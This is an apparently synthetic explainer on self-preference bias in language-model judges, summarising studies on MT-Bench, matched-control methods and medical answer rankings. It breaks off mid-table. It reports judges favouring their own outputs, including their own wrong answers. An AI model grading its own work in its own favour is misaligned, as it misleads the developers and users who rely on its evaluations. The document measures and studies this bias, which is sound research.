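# Language-model judges that favor their own outputs, compared with human self-serving bias

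## Language models as judges and the question of self-preference

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and developers also use them to grade text, most of it written by language models. The model that grades the text is called the judge, and the model that wrote it is called the generator. Often one model does both. Since 2023, many researchers have reported that judges rate their own outputs higher than they deserve. Most now call this effect self-preference, though how much of it is real is still disputed.

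### Why models grade models

A program can check a multiple-choice answer or run code, but it cannot decide which of two travel blog posts reads better. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, but an open-ended question has no single reference. People can judge such answers, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined strong language models as a substitute. They wrote MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85 percent of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 81 percent of the time.

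Later work has qualified that result. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, among them leading models of April 2026, and found raw agreement with the human labels of 79 to 85 percent. They also computed Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

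Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and the 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Some of the drop from the raw percentage probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out and the benchmark's labels include. Human disagreement on matters of taste also limits how high any judge can score. On JudgeBench, where the labels record whether an answer is correct, kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6.

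Much of the appeal of language-model judges is their low price. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested five current judges in October 2026 for *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). The judges cost between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 verdicts, and a typical verdict took three to six seconds.

Public leaderboards adopted model judges early. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023), from LMSYS, the group behind MT-Bench, listed GPT-4 grades beside a ranking based on 42,000 anonymous human votes. Companies later adopted them too, and Norman and colleagues cite hundreds of documented deployments in production systems.

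Judges also shape the models themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) lists several such uses, including constitutional AI and self-refinement. In constitutional AI, a training method, a model criticizes and compares answers against written principles, and its verdicts decide what enters the training data. In self-refinement, a model reviews and rewrites its own draft.

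A judge's verdicts can serve directly as a reward in training. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models that reason about sound, has a copy of the model compare several of the model's own lines of reasoning, two at a time. Each line of reasoning gets 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its average score against all the others becomes part of the reward. One that beats two others and ties with a third scores 2.5 / 3, or about 0.83.

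Judges also review the work of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), the judge receives the log of an agent's run and one criterion. It must mark the criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable, and quote the offending step if it finds a violation.

### One judgment in three formats

In a **pairwise comparison**, the judge receives a question, such as one Zheng and colleagues used about norms of business etiquette in Japan, and two answers labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge is told to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. The prompt does not identify the models that wrote the answers. The judge writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie.

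In **direct scoring**, the judge evaluates one answer at a time. It considers the same qualities, writes a brief explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10. A model's MT-Bench score is the average of 160 of these scores, one for each turn of the 80 questions. Direct scoring scales better than comparing pairs because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 pairs for 10 models to 4,950 for 100. However, two good answers that differ slightly can receive the same score, and scores may change when a developer replaces the judge.

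**Rubric-based evaluation** splits the verdict into separate criteria. For the question about Japan, a criterion might read "advises handing over business cards with both hands". The judge reads the answer and the criterion and returns true or false. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes the format as increasingly popular for benchmarks and for training rewards.

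HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, applies the format on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, and a single model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that each criterion carries up to 10 points, positive or negative, and that the negative ones describe things a good answer avoids. The score is the total points for all criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

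Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5 and −6 points, and the judge finds the 7-point and −6-point criteria met. The answer scores 1 point out of 12, or 8 percent. If the judge had also wrongly passed the 5-point criterion, the score would be 50 percent, so leniency on a few criteria can change the score substantially. GPT-4.1 makes such errors. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared its verdicts with 6,200 grades from physicians and found a macro-F1 of 0.71. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", and a perfect grader would score 1.

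### Reading a preference from probabilities

A one-letter verdict doesn't show how close the decision was, but researchers can often find out from the model's probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Researchers read the probabilities of the permitted answers at the point where the model is due to give its verdict.

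Panickssery and colleagues measured self-preference in summaries of news articles. They showed each judge one of its own summaries and one by another model or a human writer, and it had to choose between them by answering "1" or "2". Suppose the judge's own summary comes first, and the judge assigns a probability of 0.60 to "1" and 0.30 to "2", with the remainder on irrelevant tokens. Its preference for its own summary is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or 0.67. The researchers then swapped the summaries and asked again. If "2" now gets 0.40 and "1" gets 0.50, the preference is 0.40 / 0.90, or 0.44. The judge's score for that pair is the average of the two, 0.56, and a score above 0.5 means it favored its own summary.

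The same method makes direct scoring more precise. If a judge using a scale from 1 to 5 assigns a probability of 0.1 to "3", 0.6 to "4" and 0.3 to "5", the probability-weighted average is 4.2, while the written rating would be 4. To compare the two formats, Panickssery and colleagues divided the judge's rating of its own text by the sum of its ratings for both texts. A judge that rated its own text 4.2 and the other text 3.8 would therefore score 0.525.

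These scores can be used to check for self-preference without human raters. Two models judge the same pair of texts, one written by each model. If both models gave the pair the same scores, their scores for their own texts would add up to 1. Panickssery and colleagues found sums above 1, so each model scored its own text higher than the other model did. The sums don't show which judge was closer to the truth.

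### Position bias

The researchers asked twice because judges tend to favor an answer for its position in the prompt, which can be mistaken for self-preference. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with the question about Japan. GPT-4 picked GPT-3.5's answer as more detailed when it came first, but picked Vicuna-13B's answer for the same reason when that one came first.

To measure this bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and showed the two similar answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46 percent, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24 percent. Claude-v1 chose the first answer regardless of order in 75 percent of cases. This was partly due to a bias toward the name "Assistant A", since changing the names raised its consistency to 56 percent. The test was hard because even people could barely tell some pairs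 apart, and position matters most when two answers are close in quality, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes.

This bias has largely disappeared in the best judges of 2026. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts in 100 changed after a swap, beyond those that changed when they repeated the prompt unchanged. The count was at most 6 for each of the five current models, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older models.

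Position bias varies more among smaller models, and it also varies by task. Norman and colleagues found only a slight position bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, the same model chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders once. A judge that reliably repeats its verdicts can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts in Norman and colleagues' tests, but it had the strongest position bias of all the models they tested.

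The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if an answer won in both orders, and called everything else a tie. Pombal and colleagues also counted a win if the other order gave a tie. If the judge gives probabilities, they can be averaged over the two orders. Another option, which needs only one run per question, is to assign the order at random so that the errors cancel out over many questions.

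Swapping the answers' positions doubles the cost and has other drawbacks. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading pairs. *OSCAR* (2026), which proposes a statistical correction for rankings, finds that averaged verdicts can still understate how strongly a judge responds to quality. For the judge Llama-4-Scout, they showed only 54 percent of the sensitivity found after properly adjusting for position.

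Direct scoring and single-criterion rubrics present one answer at a time, so there is no order of answers to swap. Other parts of the prompt still have an order, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shuffles the score options and the list of criteria to test whether that order affects the scores.

### How the idea began

Zheng and colleagues also gave self-preference its first name, "self-enhancement bias". They borrowed the term from social psychology, where Jonathon Brown had used it in 1986 for the way people evaluate themselves and others. They applied it to judges that "may favor the answers generated by themselves".

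"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared how often each of six models won on MT-Bench according to human raters and according to each model judge. If a model wins more often when it is the judge than when people are, the difference may be bias. GPT-4's win rate was 10 percent higher under its own judging than under human judging, and Claude-v1's was 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the judges that did also favored some other models.

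Zheng and colleagues wrote that they could not determine whether the bias existed, because they had little data and the differences were small. They also explained that testing for it would require holding the quality of an answer fixed while changing only its author, and that it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without making it better or worse. Researchers have been working on this problem ever since.

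Many later papers credit the 2023 study with discovering the effect, but Zheng and colleagues did not claim that much. The three judges they tested are long out of date. More evidence has appeared since, including *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them.

### What the terms mean

"Self-preference" has mostly replaced the older name, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats the two as synonyms. Broadly, self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, whatever the cause. Some definitions are narrower. Pombal and colleagues count only unjust favor, since a judge can have good reason to prefer its own answer. The clearest case of unjust favor is harmful self-preference, in which the judge prefers its own output even though it is worse or wrong.

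Family preference is a judge's tendency to favor other models from the same developer's series, as when Google's Gemma 3 27B favors the smaller Gemma 3 12B. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates it from self-preference by never having a judge grade its own outputs.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own outputs from those of other models or people. Panickssery and colleagues tested whether this ability drives self-preference. They use the word "self" without claiming that a model has any notion of itself. A model could show either self-recognition or self-preference without the other.

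Human self-serving bias is the tendency to judge facts, fairness or causes in one's own favor, as when a student credits a good grade to talent and blames a bad one on an unfair exam.

Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on three questions that the 2023 study left open. The first is whether the effect is real, or whether strong models write better answers and then grade them correctly. If it is real, the second is whether it comes from judges recognizing their own writing, preferring familiar text, or seeing a label that names the author. The third is whether the comparison with people fits, since the student has a reputation to protect and a judge may have nothing at stake.

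## Separating bias from better answers

A model that writes the better answer in most comparisons should also choose its own answer in most comparisons, so a high rate of choosing itself does not prove bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this objection to the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a judge's preference for its own answers was justified. Two models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, answered 500 general instructions, and each then judged all the pairs of answers. Qwen chose its own answers 52.3 percent of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's 50.0 percent of the time. Three other models, voting together, preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 percent of the time. By that standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, and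 the gap between the two judges came from Llama favoring its own.

### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

To tell bias from merit, researchers need a reference label for each pair, meaning a verdict from some source other than the judge. A program can supply it by checking the answers, and so can human raters or a group of neutral models. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use such labels to define three quantities:

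- SP, the self-preference rate, is the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses its own answer.
- Acc, the true win rate, is the share in which its own answer really is the better one.
- Bias is the difference between them, SP − Acc.

Two more rates show where the bias comes from. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is how often the judge chooses its own answer when that answer is better. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is how often it chooses its own answer when that answer is worse, so it measures harmful self-preference. The overall rate is a weighted average of the two:

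SP = Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP

Subtracting Acc from both sides gives

Bias = (1 − Acc)·ILSP − Acc·(1 − LSP)

The first term covers comparisons in which the judge picks its own output although the other one is better, and the second covers those in which it picks the other output although its own is better.

Suppose a judge compares 100 of its answers with another model's, and its own answer is better in 60 of them. It chooses its own answer in 54 of those 60 comparisons and in 20 of the other 40. SP is therefore 74 percent, Acc is 60 percent, and the bias is 14 points. In the formula, unearned credit is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20 points, and unrecognized merit is 0.60 × 0.10, or 6 points. Subtracting the second from the first also gives 14 points.

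A poor judge can have a small bias because one term offsets the other. If this judge had recognized only 40 of its 60 better answers, it would have chosen itself 60 times out of 100. Its bias would have been zero even though 40 of its 100 verdicts were wrong. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP.

### Tests on mathematics, facts and code

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided disputes about quality by choosing tasks that a program can mark: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (from the MMLU benchmark), and a set of Python programming tasks with test cases (MBPP+). The judges were eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Each judge compared its own answers with those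 of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It judged each pair in both orders, without reasoning first.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges. On pairs with exactly one correct answer, a model's accuracy at the task correlated with its accuracy as a judge at 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for facts and 0.90 for code. The better solvers also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82.

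When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer and only one of the two answers was right, its own was right about 97 percent of the time on mathematics, 84 percent on facts and 85 percent on code. For the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 52, 33 and 53 percent. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly justified.

This measure favors strong models, however. A strong model facing weak opponents would be right most of the time even if it always chose its own answer without reading either one. The harmful rate is a harder test because it covers only the pairs where the judge's answer was wrong and the opponent's was right.

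The best solvers made the fewest mistakes, but on those pairs they usually chose their own wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86 percent of the time on mathematics, 73 percent on facts and 63 percent on code, compared with 33, 30 and 44 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. The rate of these harmful choices rose with ability on mathematics and facts, and less clearly on code.

The 86 percent needs some caution because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only 53 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 50 percent against Mistral-Small. A strong model is seldom wrong where a weak one is right, so some of the 100 percent rates probably rest on a handful of problems. On factual questions, the rate ranged from 21 percent against GPT-4o to 100 percent against Llama-3.2-1B. If the judge simply favored its own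 answers, the rate should not vary so much with the opponent. Perhaps GPT-4o explained its correct answers more convincingly.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found less bias in larger models. Against the same opponent, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. This is consistent with the previous result because the formula multiplies the harmful rate by 1 − Acc, the share of comparisons that the judge should lose. A larger model can therefore have less bias overall and still be more likely to choose its own answer when that answer is worse. For example, a judge that should lose 5 percent of comparisons and wrongly chooses itself in 86 percent of those cases gains about 4 points of unearned credit. One that should lose 60 percent gains about 20 points with a harmful rate of only 33 percent.

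### Comparing one wrong answer with another

A judge can have a high harmful rate without favoring itself. Suppose a model works out 7 × 8 as 54. If it repeats the error when it grades, it will mark 54 as correct no matter who wrote it. If the question is too hard for the model, it may guess, and a judge that guesses between two answers chooses its own wrong answer half the time.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore define self-preference more strictly, as the extra probability that a judge favors its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer by another model. They measure it in four steps:

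1. Find a question on which the judge's answer loses to an opponent's answer, according to the reference label.
2. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lose to that opponent's answer.
3. Ask the judge to compare the opponent's answer with its own, and then with each of these substitutes.
4. Subtract the average probability of choosing a substitute from the probability of choosing its own answer.

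The losing answer and its author change, but the question and the opponent's answer stay the same, so the difficulty does too. A statistical test then checks whether the average difference is above zero.

In the invented example, the judge chose its own answer in 20 of the 40 comparisons it should have lost, a harmful rate of 50 percent. Suppose it also chooses another model's equally wrong answer in 18 of those 40. Then its preference for its own answers accounts for only 5 percentage points of the harmful rate, or 2 of the original 100 comparisons.

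Roytburg and colleagues used this control to rerun the experiments from four earlier studies, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Chen, Wang and colleagues. The reruns covered 37,448 evaluation pairs. The table below gives some of the results in percent, with the middle column calculated by subtraction.

| Judge and task | Chooses its own losing answer | Chooses another model's losing answer | Excess |
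|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, facts | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, facts | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code | 50.1 | 50.5 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general instructions | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |

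The raw rates here are lower than some that Chen, Wei and colleagues reported for the same judges, probably partly because the scoring differs. Roytburg and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over both orders, while Chen, Wei and colleagues count a full win for an answer that wins in one order and ties in the other.

The last row explains the very large bias that Chen, Wang and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-0.5B. This tiny model chose the losing answer half the time, whether that answer was its own or another model's, so it was guessing. Because its answers were usually worse than its opponent's, guessing gave it far more wins than accurate judging would have.

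The control also changes which judges look most biased, and therefore which ones to correct first. On code, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest raw rate of the eleven judges but no excess, while Qwen2.5-72B had the largest excess despite one of the lower raw rates.

### What the 90 percent means

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the judge's uncertainty accounts for 89.6 percent of measured self-preference on average, leaving 10.4 percent above the control. The body of the paper shows that the 89.6 percent is the share the control removes, although the abstract alone could be read to mean that this share remains.

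The figure matches the plain average of the percentage changes for 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding news summaries. In 17 of the 50, the excess is zero or negative, so the change counts as a fall of 100 percent or more, such as 167 percent for Llama-3.2-3B on facts. Capping each fall at 100 percent would lower the average to about 85 percent, so falls above 100 percent account for only part of the headline figure.

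The starting point matters more, because before the correction every vote for one's own losing answer counts as self-preference, even if the judge is flipping a coin. Measured from there, Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference on facts falls by 69 percent. The same numbers also mean that this judge was nearly one and a half times as likely to choose a losing answer when it had written the answer itself. Both descriptions are correct, but the second still gives reason for concern.

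The remaining excess is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 28 of the 50 combinations, whereas chance alone would produce two or three such results. It is clearest in the larger judges and in the Qwen2.5 series. Seven of the 11 judges show no excess on mathematics, while seven show a significant one on facts. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may have led the judges to favor certain styles of persuasion, which also appear in their own answers. They claim only that earlier studies overstated self-preference and often attributed it to the wrong models, not that it is imaginary.

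Roytburg and colleagues also offer evidence from entropy, a measure of how undecided a judge is. It is highest when the judge gives both answers a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero when the judge is certain. Judges that were undecided about their own losing answers were about equally undecided about other models' losing answers, with a correlation of 0.85. They take this as a sign that the hard questions cause the uncertainty, whoever wrote the answers. But entropy doesn't show which answer the judge prefers, which weakens this evidence. A judge might give another model's losing answer a probability of 0.3 and, in a separate comparison, give its own losing answer 0.7. The entropy is the same in both cases, even though the judge has changed its verdict in its own favor.

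### Are two wrong answers equally wrong?

The control guarantees only that both answers lose to the same competing answer. One of them may be much closer to the truth, or more convincing. On a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is B, the judge may have answered C and the substitute may have answered D. If the judge arrives at C again while grading, it will prefer C for its content, which will look like self-preference.

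Roytburg and colleagues tested this by keeping only the substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the explanations differed. Three judges still favored themselves on average across mathematics, facts and code: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. All three results are at least three standard errors above zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. For the other eight judges, the average was below zero. This is probably the paper's best evidence that some large models favor their own wrong answers for reasons beyond the conclusion. It does not identify the cause, since a judge may simply find its own reasoning more familiar.

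The substitutes may also come from better or worse models than the judge. Overall they match well, with a correlation of 0.85 between the judges' win rates and the average win rates of their substitutes. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the analysis with only the two models closest to each judge in accuracy. The excess was then 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 3.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 2.1 for Llama-3.3-70B, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Only Qwen2.5-72B remains about two standard errors above zero. Roytburg and colleagues read both checks as support for their main result. The checks do support it for the typical judge, but the choice of substitutes can change the conclusion about a particular model.

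Some substitutes come from the judge's own model family. If a judge also favors models from its family, subtracting these substitutes' scores would hide part of the effect. Roytburg and colleagues removed them and found little change.

Small samples are harder to fix, because only a model's mistakes count here and a strong model makes few of them. On mathematics, the excess of 20.0 points for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 wrong answers.

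### Who decides which answer is better?

A program can check answers in mathematics and code. For general instructions, translation and truthfulness, Roytburg and colleagues reused the reference labels of Chen, Wang and colleagues, which come from a vote among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the three was a judge under test, so they had no answers of their own to favor. They could still share other preferences, such as for a certain format.

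Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the vote with the judgments of human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model won 66 percent of the pairs by the vote and 63 percent according to the annotators, but the vote and the annotators agreed on only 74 percent of individual pairs.

That is good enough for estimating an overall win rate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. It is a bigger problem for the harmful rate, which depends on each label. Suppose a judge always agrees with people, and its own answers are better in 60 of 100 comparisons. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, they will show 45 losses for the judge's answers, including 15 comparisons where its answer was better and it correctly chose that answer. The judge would then have a harmful rate of 33 percent despite making no mistakes. The matched control should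 remove some of this error, since the substitutes get their labels from the same source, but probably not all of it.

Agreement among the three models also doesn't prove that their judgments are correct, because models with similar training can make the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues found fairly high agreement, with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68 between each pair of models, but they recommend human labels for future work on subjective tasks.

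Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had already used human labels. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each answer on up to six qualities, such as helpfulness and completeness. The same nine models then scored the answers as judges. The analysis fits an equation to all the scores, which in simplified form is

judge's score = δ + β·(human score) + γ·(1 if the judge wrote the answer, otherwise 0)

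Here δ stands for the judge's general leniency, β for how closely it follows the human scores, and γ for the extra points it gives its own answers. With δ at 0, β at 0.8 and γ at 0.25, the judge would give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's if people had rated both at 0.5. The full equation has a separate term for answers by models related to the judge.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves extra points. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down. The effects were small, around 0.02, when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the same size, so a bias this small could change which of them ranked higher.

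Random scoring cannot explain these results, because it would give a γ of about zero. But a judge that repeats its own mistakes when it grades would also have a positive γ. The equation has no matched wrong answers to rule that out, and it doesn't separate deserved self-preference from harmful self-preference.

The human scores also have problems. All three raters agreed 81 percent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa discounts chance agreement, averaged only 0.28. Most answers received high scores, which makes chance agreement more likely and lowers alpha. If the raters missed real differences in quality that a judge picked up, the equation would count deserved credit as bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore replaced the human scores with average scores from models outside each judge's family, and the pattern held. It also held when they adjusted for answer length.

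Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, test judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. In one such pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it. A fair judge should have no strong reason to prefer either one. To account for preferences unrelated to authorship, the method subtracts a baseline measured on comparisons that leave out the judge's own answers. It also excludes judges that cannot reliably pick the better answer when the scores differ by at least 2.5 points, because a judge that guesses could appear unbiased.

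The margin of 0.25 is the weak point because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, and only 48 percent of their ratings were within 0.25 of each other. Averaging the two scores reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues also had three experts sort 1,000 answers, deliberately chosen as close cases, into groups of equal quality. The experts' groups and the automatic method agreed on 79.8 percent of the pairs. Random errors in the remaining pairs would mostly cancel out. But if the two scoring models consistently underrated one judge's answers, that judge would seem to favor itself whenever it rated them accurately.

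## How strongly current models favor their own answers

Most of the judges in the matched comparisons date from 2024, and several of the small ones were guessing. Newer judges guess less, so uncertainty should explain less of their behavior. In experiments from 2026, many of them still favored their own answers. The size of the effect depends on the task and the measure, and some models give their own answers lower scores.

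### Eight models rank answers to physicians' questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, used 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, answered every question. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question, presented in random order without model names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and ranked the eight answers without ties.

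The main measure is Answer Rank Bias. For the answer that model j gave to question q, it is

D(j,q) = [1 / (J − 1)] · Σ r(k,q,j) − r(j,q,j), summed over all judges k other than j

Here r(k,q,j) is the rank that judge k gives the answer, and J is the number of judges, which is eight. The first term is the average rank from the seven outside judges, and the second is the rank from the model that wrote the answer. If the outside judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. Every judge ranks the same text, so writing well does not raise a model's score on this measure.

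On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), out of a possible seven. All eight judges favored their own answers, and correcting for the order of the answers left the average unchanged.

| Judge | Average rank of its answers | Answer Rank Bias | Score bias | Rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
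| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last column shows where each judge ranked its own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol put its own answers near second place on average (about 1.7), while the outside judges put the same answers near fifth (about 4.7).

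Claude Opus 5's measured bias was lower than Sol's, at 0.97, but it could not have exceeded 1.0 because the outside judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0. We therefore can't tell from this measure whether Opus 5 is less biased than Sol.

Score bias is the difference in points, rather than ranks, between a judge's rating of its own answer and outside judges' ratings of the same answer. It often gives a different result from the rank measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet ranked them above almost all the others. A strict judge can score its own answer low and the other answers even lower, so Ansari and colleagues rely on ranks.

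### When careless judging looks like self-preference

Ranks can also mislead, because a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones pulls all of them toward the middle of the list, which helps a model whose answers are poor. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following complicated instructions, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored its own answers 2.8 points higher than two other judges did. But it also scored two unrelated weak models higher, Qwen3.5 4B by 3.9 points and Qwen3 32B by 3.0, and scored Claude Opus 4.6 lower by 3.4. It was compressing the whole range of scores, with no clear sign of self-preference.

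Random ranking would put a model's own answers at 4.5 on average, so it could also explain the positive results for the two Qwen judges in the medical rankings, whose answers the other judges placed near the bottom. It can't explain the results for the other six judges, which all ranked their own answers better than 4.5, even though the outside judges had ranked some of them slightly worse than that.

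### What changes the effect, and what does not

To check whether the five scoring criteria favored a style that some models share, Ansari and colleagues had the judges rank answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. The average bias was 1.26 positions, about the same as before, and only Qwen 3.8 27B no longer showed a clear effect. Across medical fields, the bias ranged from 0.91 positions in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine, a difference that could be due to chance.

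Answers twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher. However, judges showed less self-preference on their longer answers to single questions and more on their longer consultations, so length does not explain self-preference in both settings.

The consultations came from a second experiment, in which the eight models played the physician in 200 teaching cases and Mistral Small 3.1 played the patient. The judges ranked each conversation after two, four, six and eight turns. Average bias stayed between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, roughly half the figure for single questions, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

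The rank measure shows that Qwen 3.5 122B favored its own conversations at every length, ranking them higher than the outside judges did. The share of rivals it placed below itself fell from 73 percent after two turns to 30 percent after eight, which alone would suggest that its bias had vanished. But its conversations also fell from first of the eight to last over the same range.

Judges also ranked the two answers from their own developer 1.27 positions higher than judges from other developers did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show that judges favor their sibling, the other model from the same developer. If they do, the main figure of 1.22 is slightly too low, because one of the seven outside judges is always a sibling.

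Each model answered each question only once, and the physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete. If Sol detected clinical errors that the other judges missed, some of its preference for its own answers would be justified.

### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by using criteria with known answers. Some came from IFEval, whose 541 prompts contain instructions such as "no commas". Others were 5,685 software tests from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. For each test, the judge had to decide whether a piece of code would pass. Twelve models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several from the Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 series, wrote the answers and judged them.

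The measure starts with the criteria that an answer fails. O(J,G) is the share of model G's failures that judge J wrongly marks as passes. The self-preference ratio is then

ratio = O(J,J) / (average of O(J,G) over models G from other families)

A ratio of 1 means that the judge wrongly passes its own failed outputs at the same rate as those of unrelated models. A lenient judge can still have a ratio of 1, because leniency raises both rates.

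On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly so. The effect was stronger on code, where eight judges had ratios clearly above 1. These five show the range:

| Judge, on code | Own failures marked as passes | Unrelated models' failures marked as passes | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
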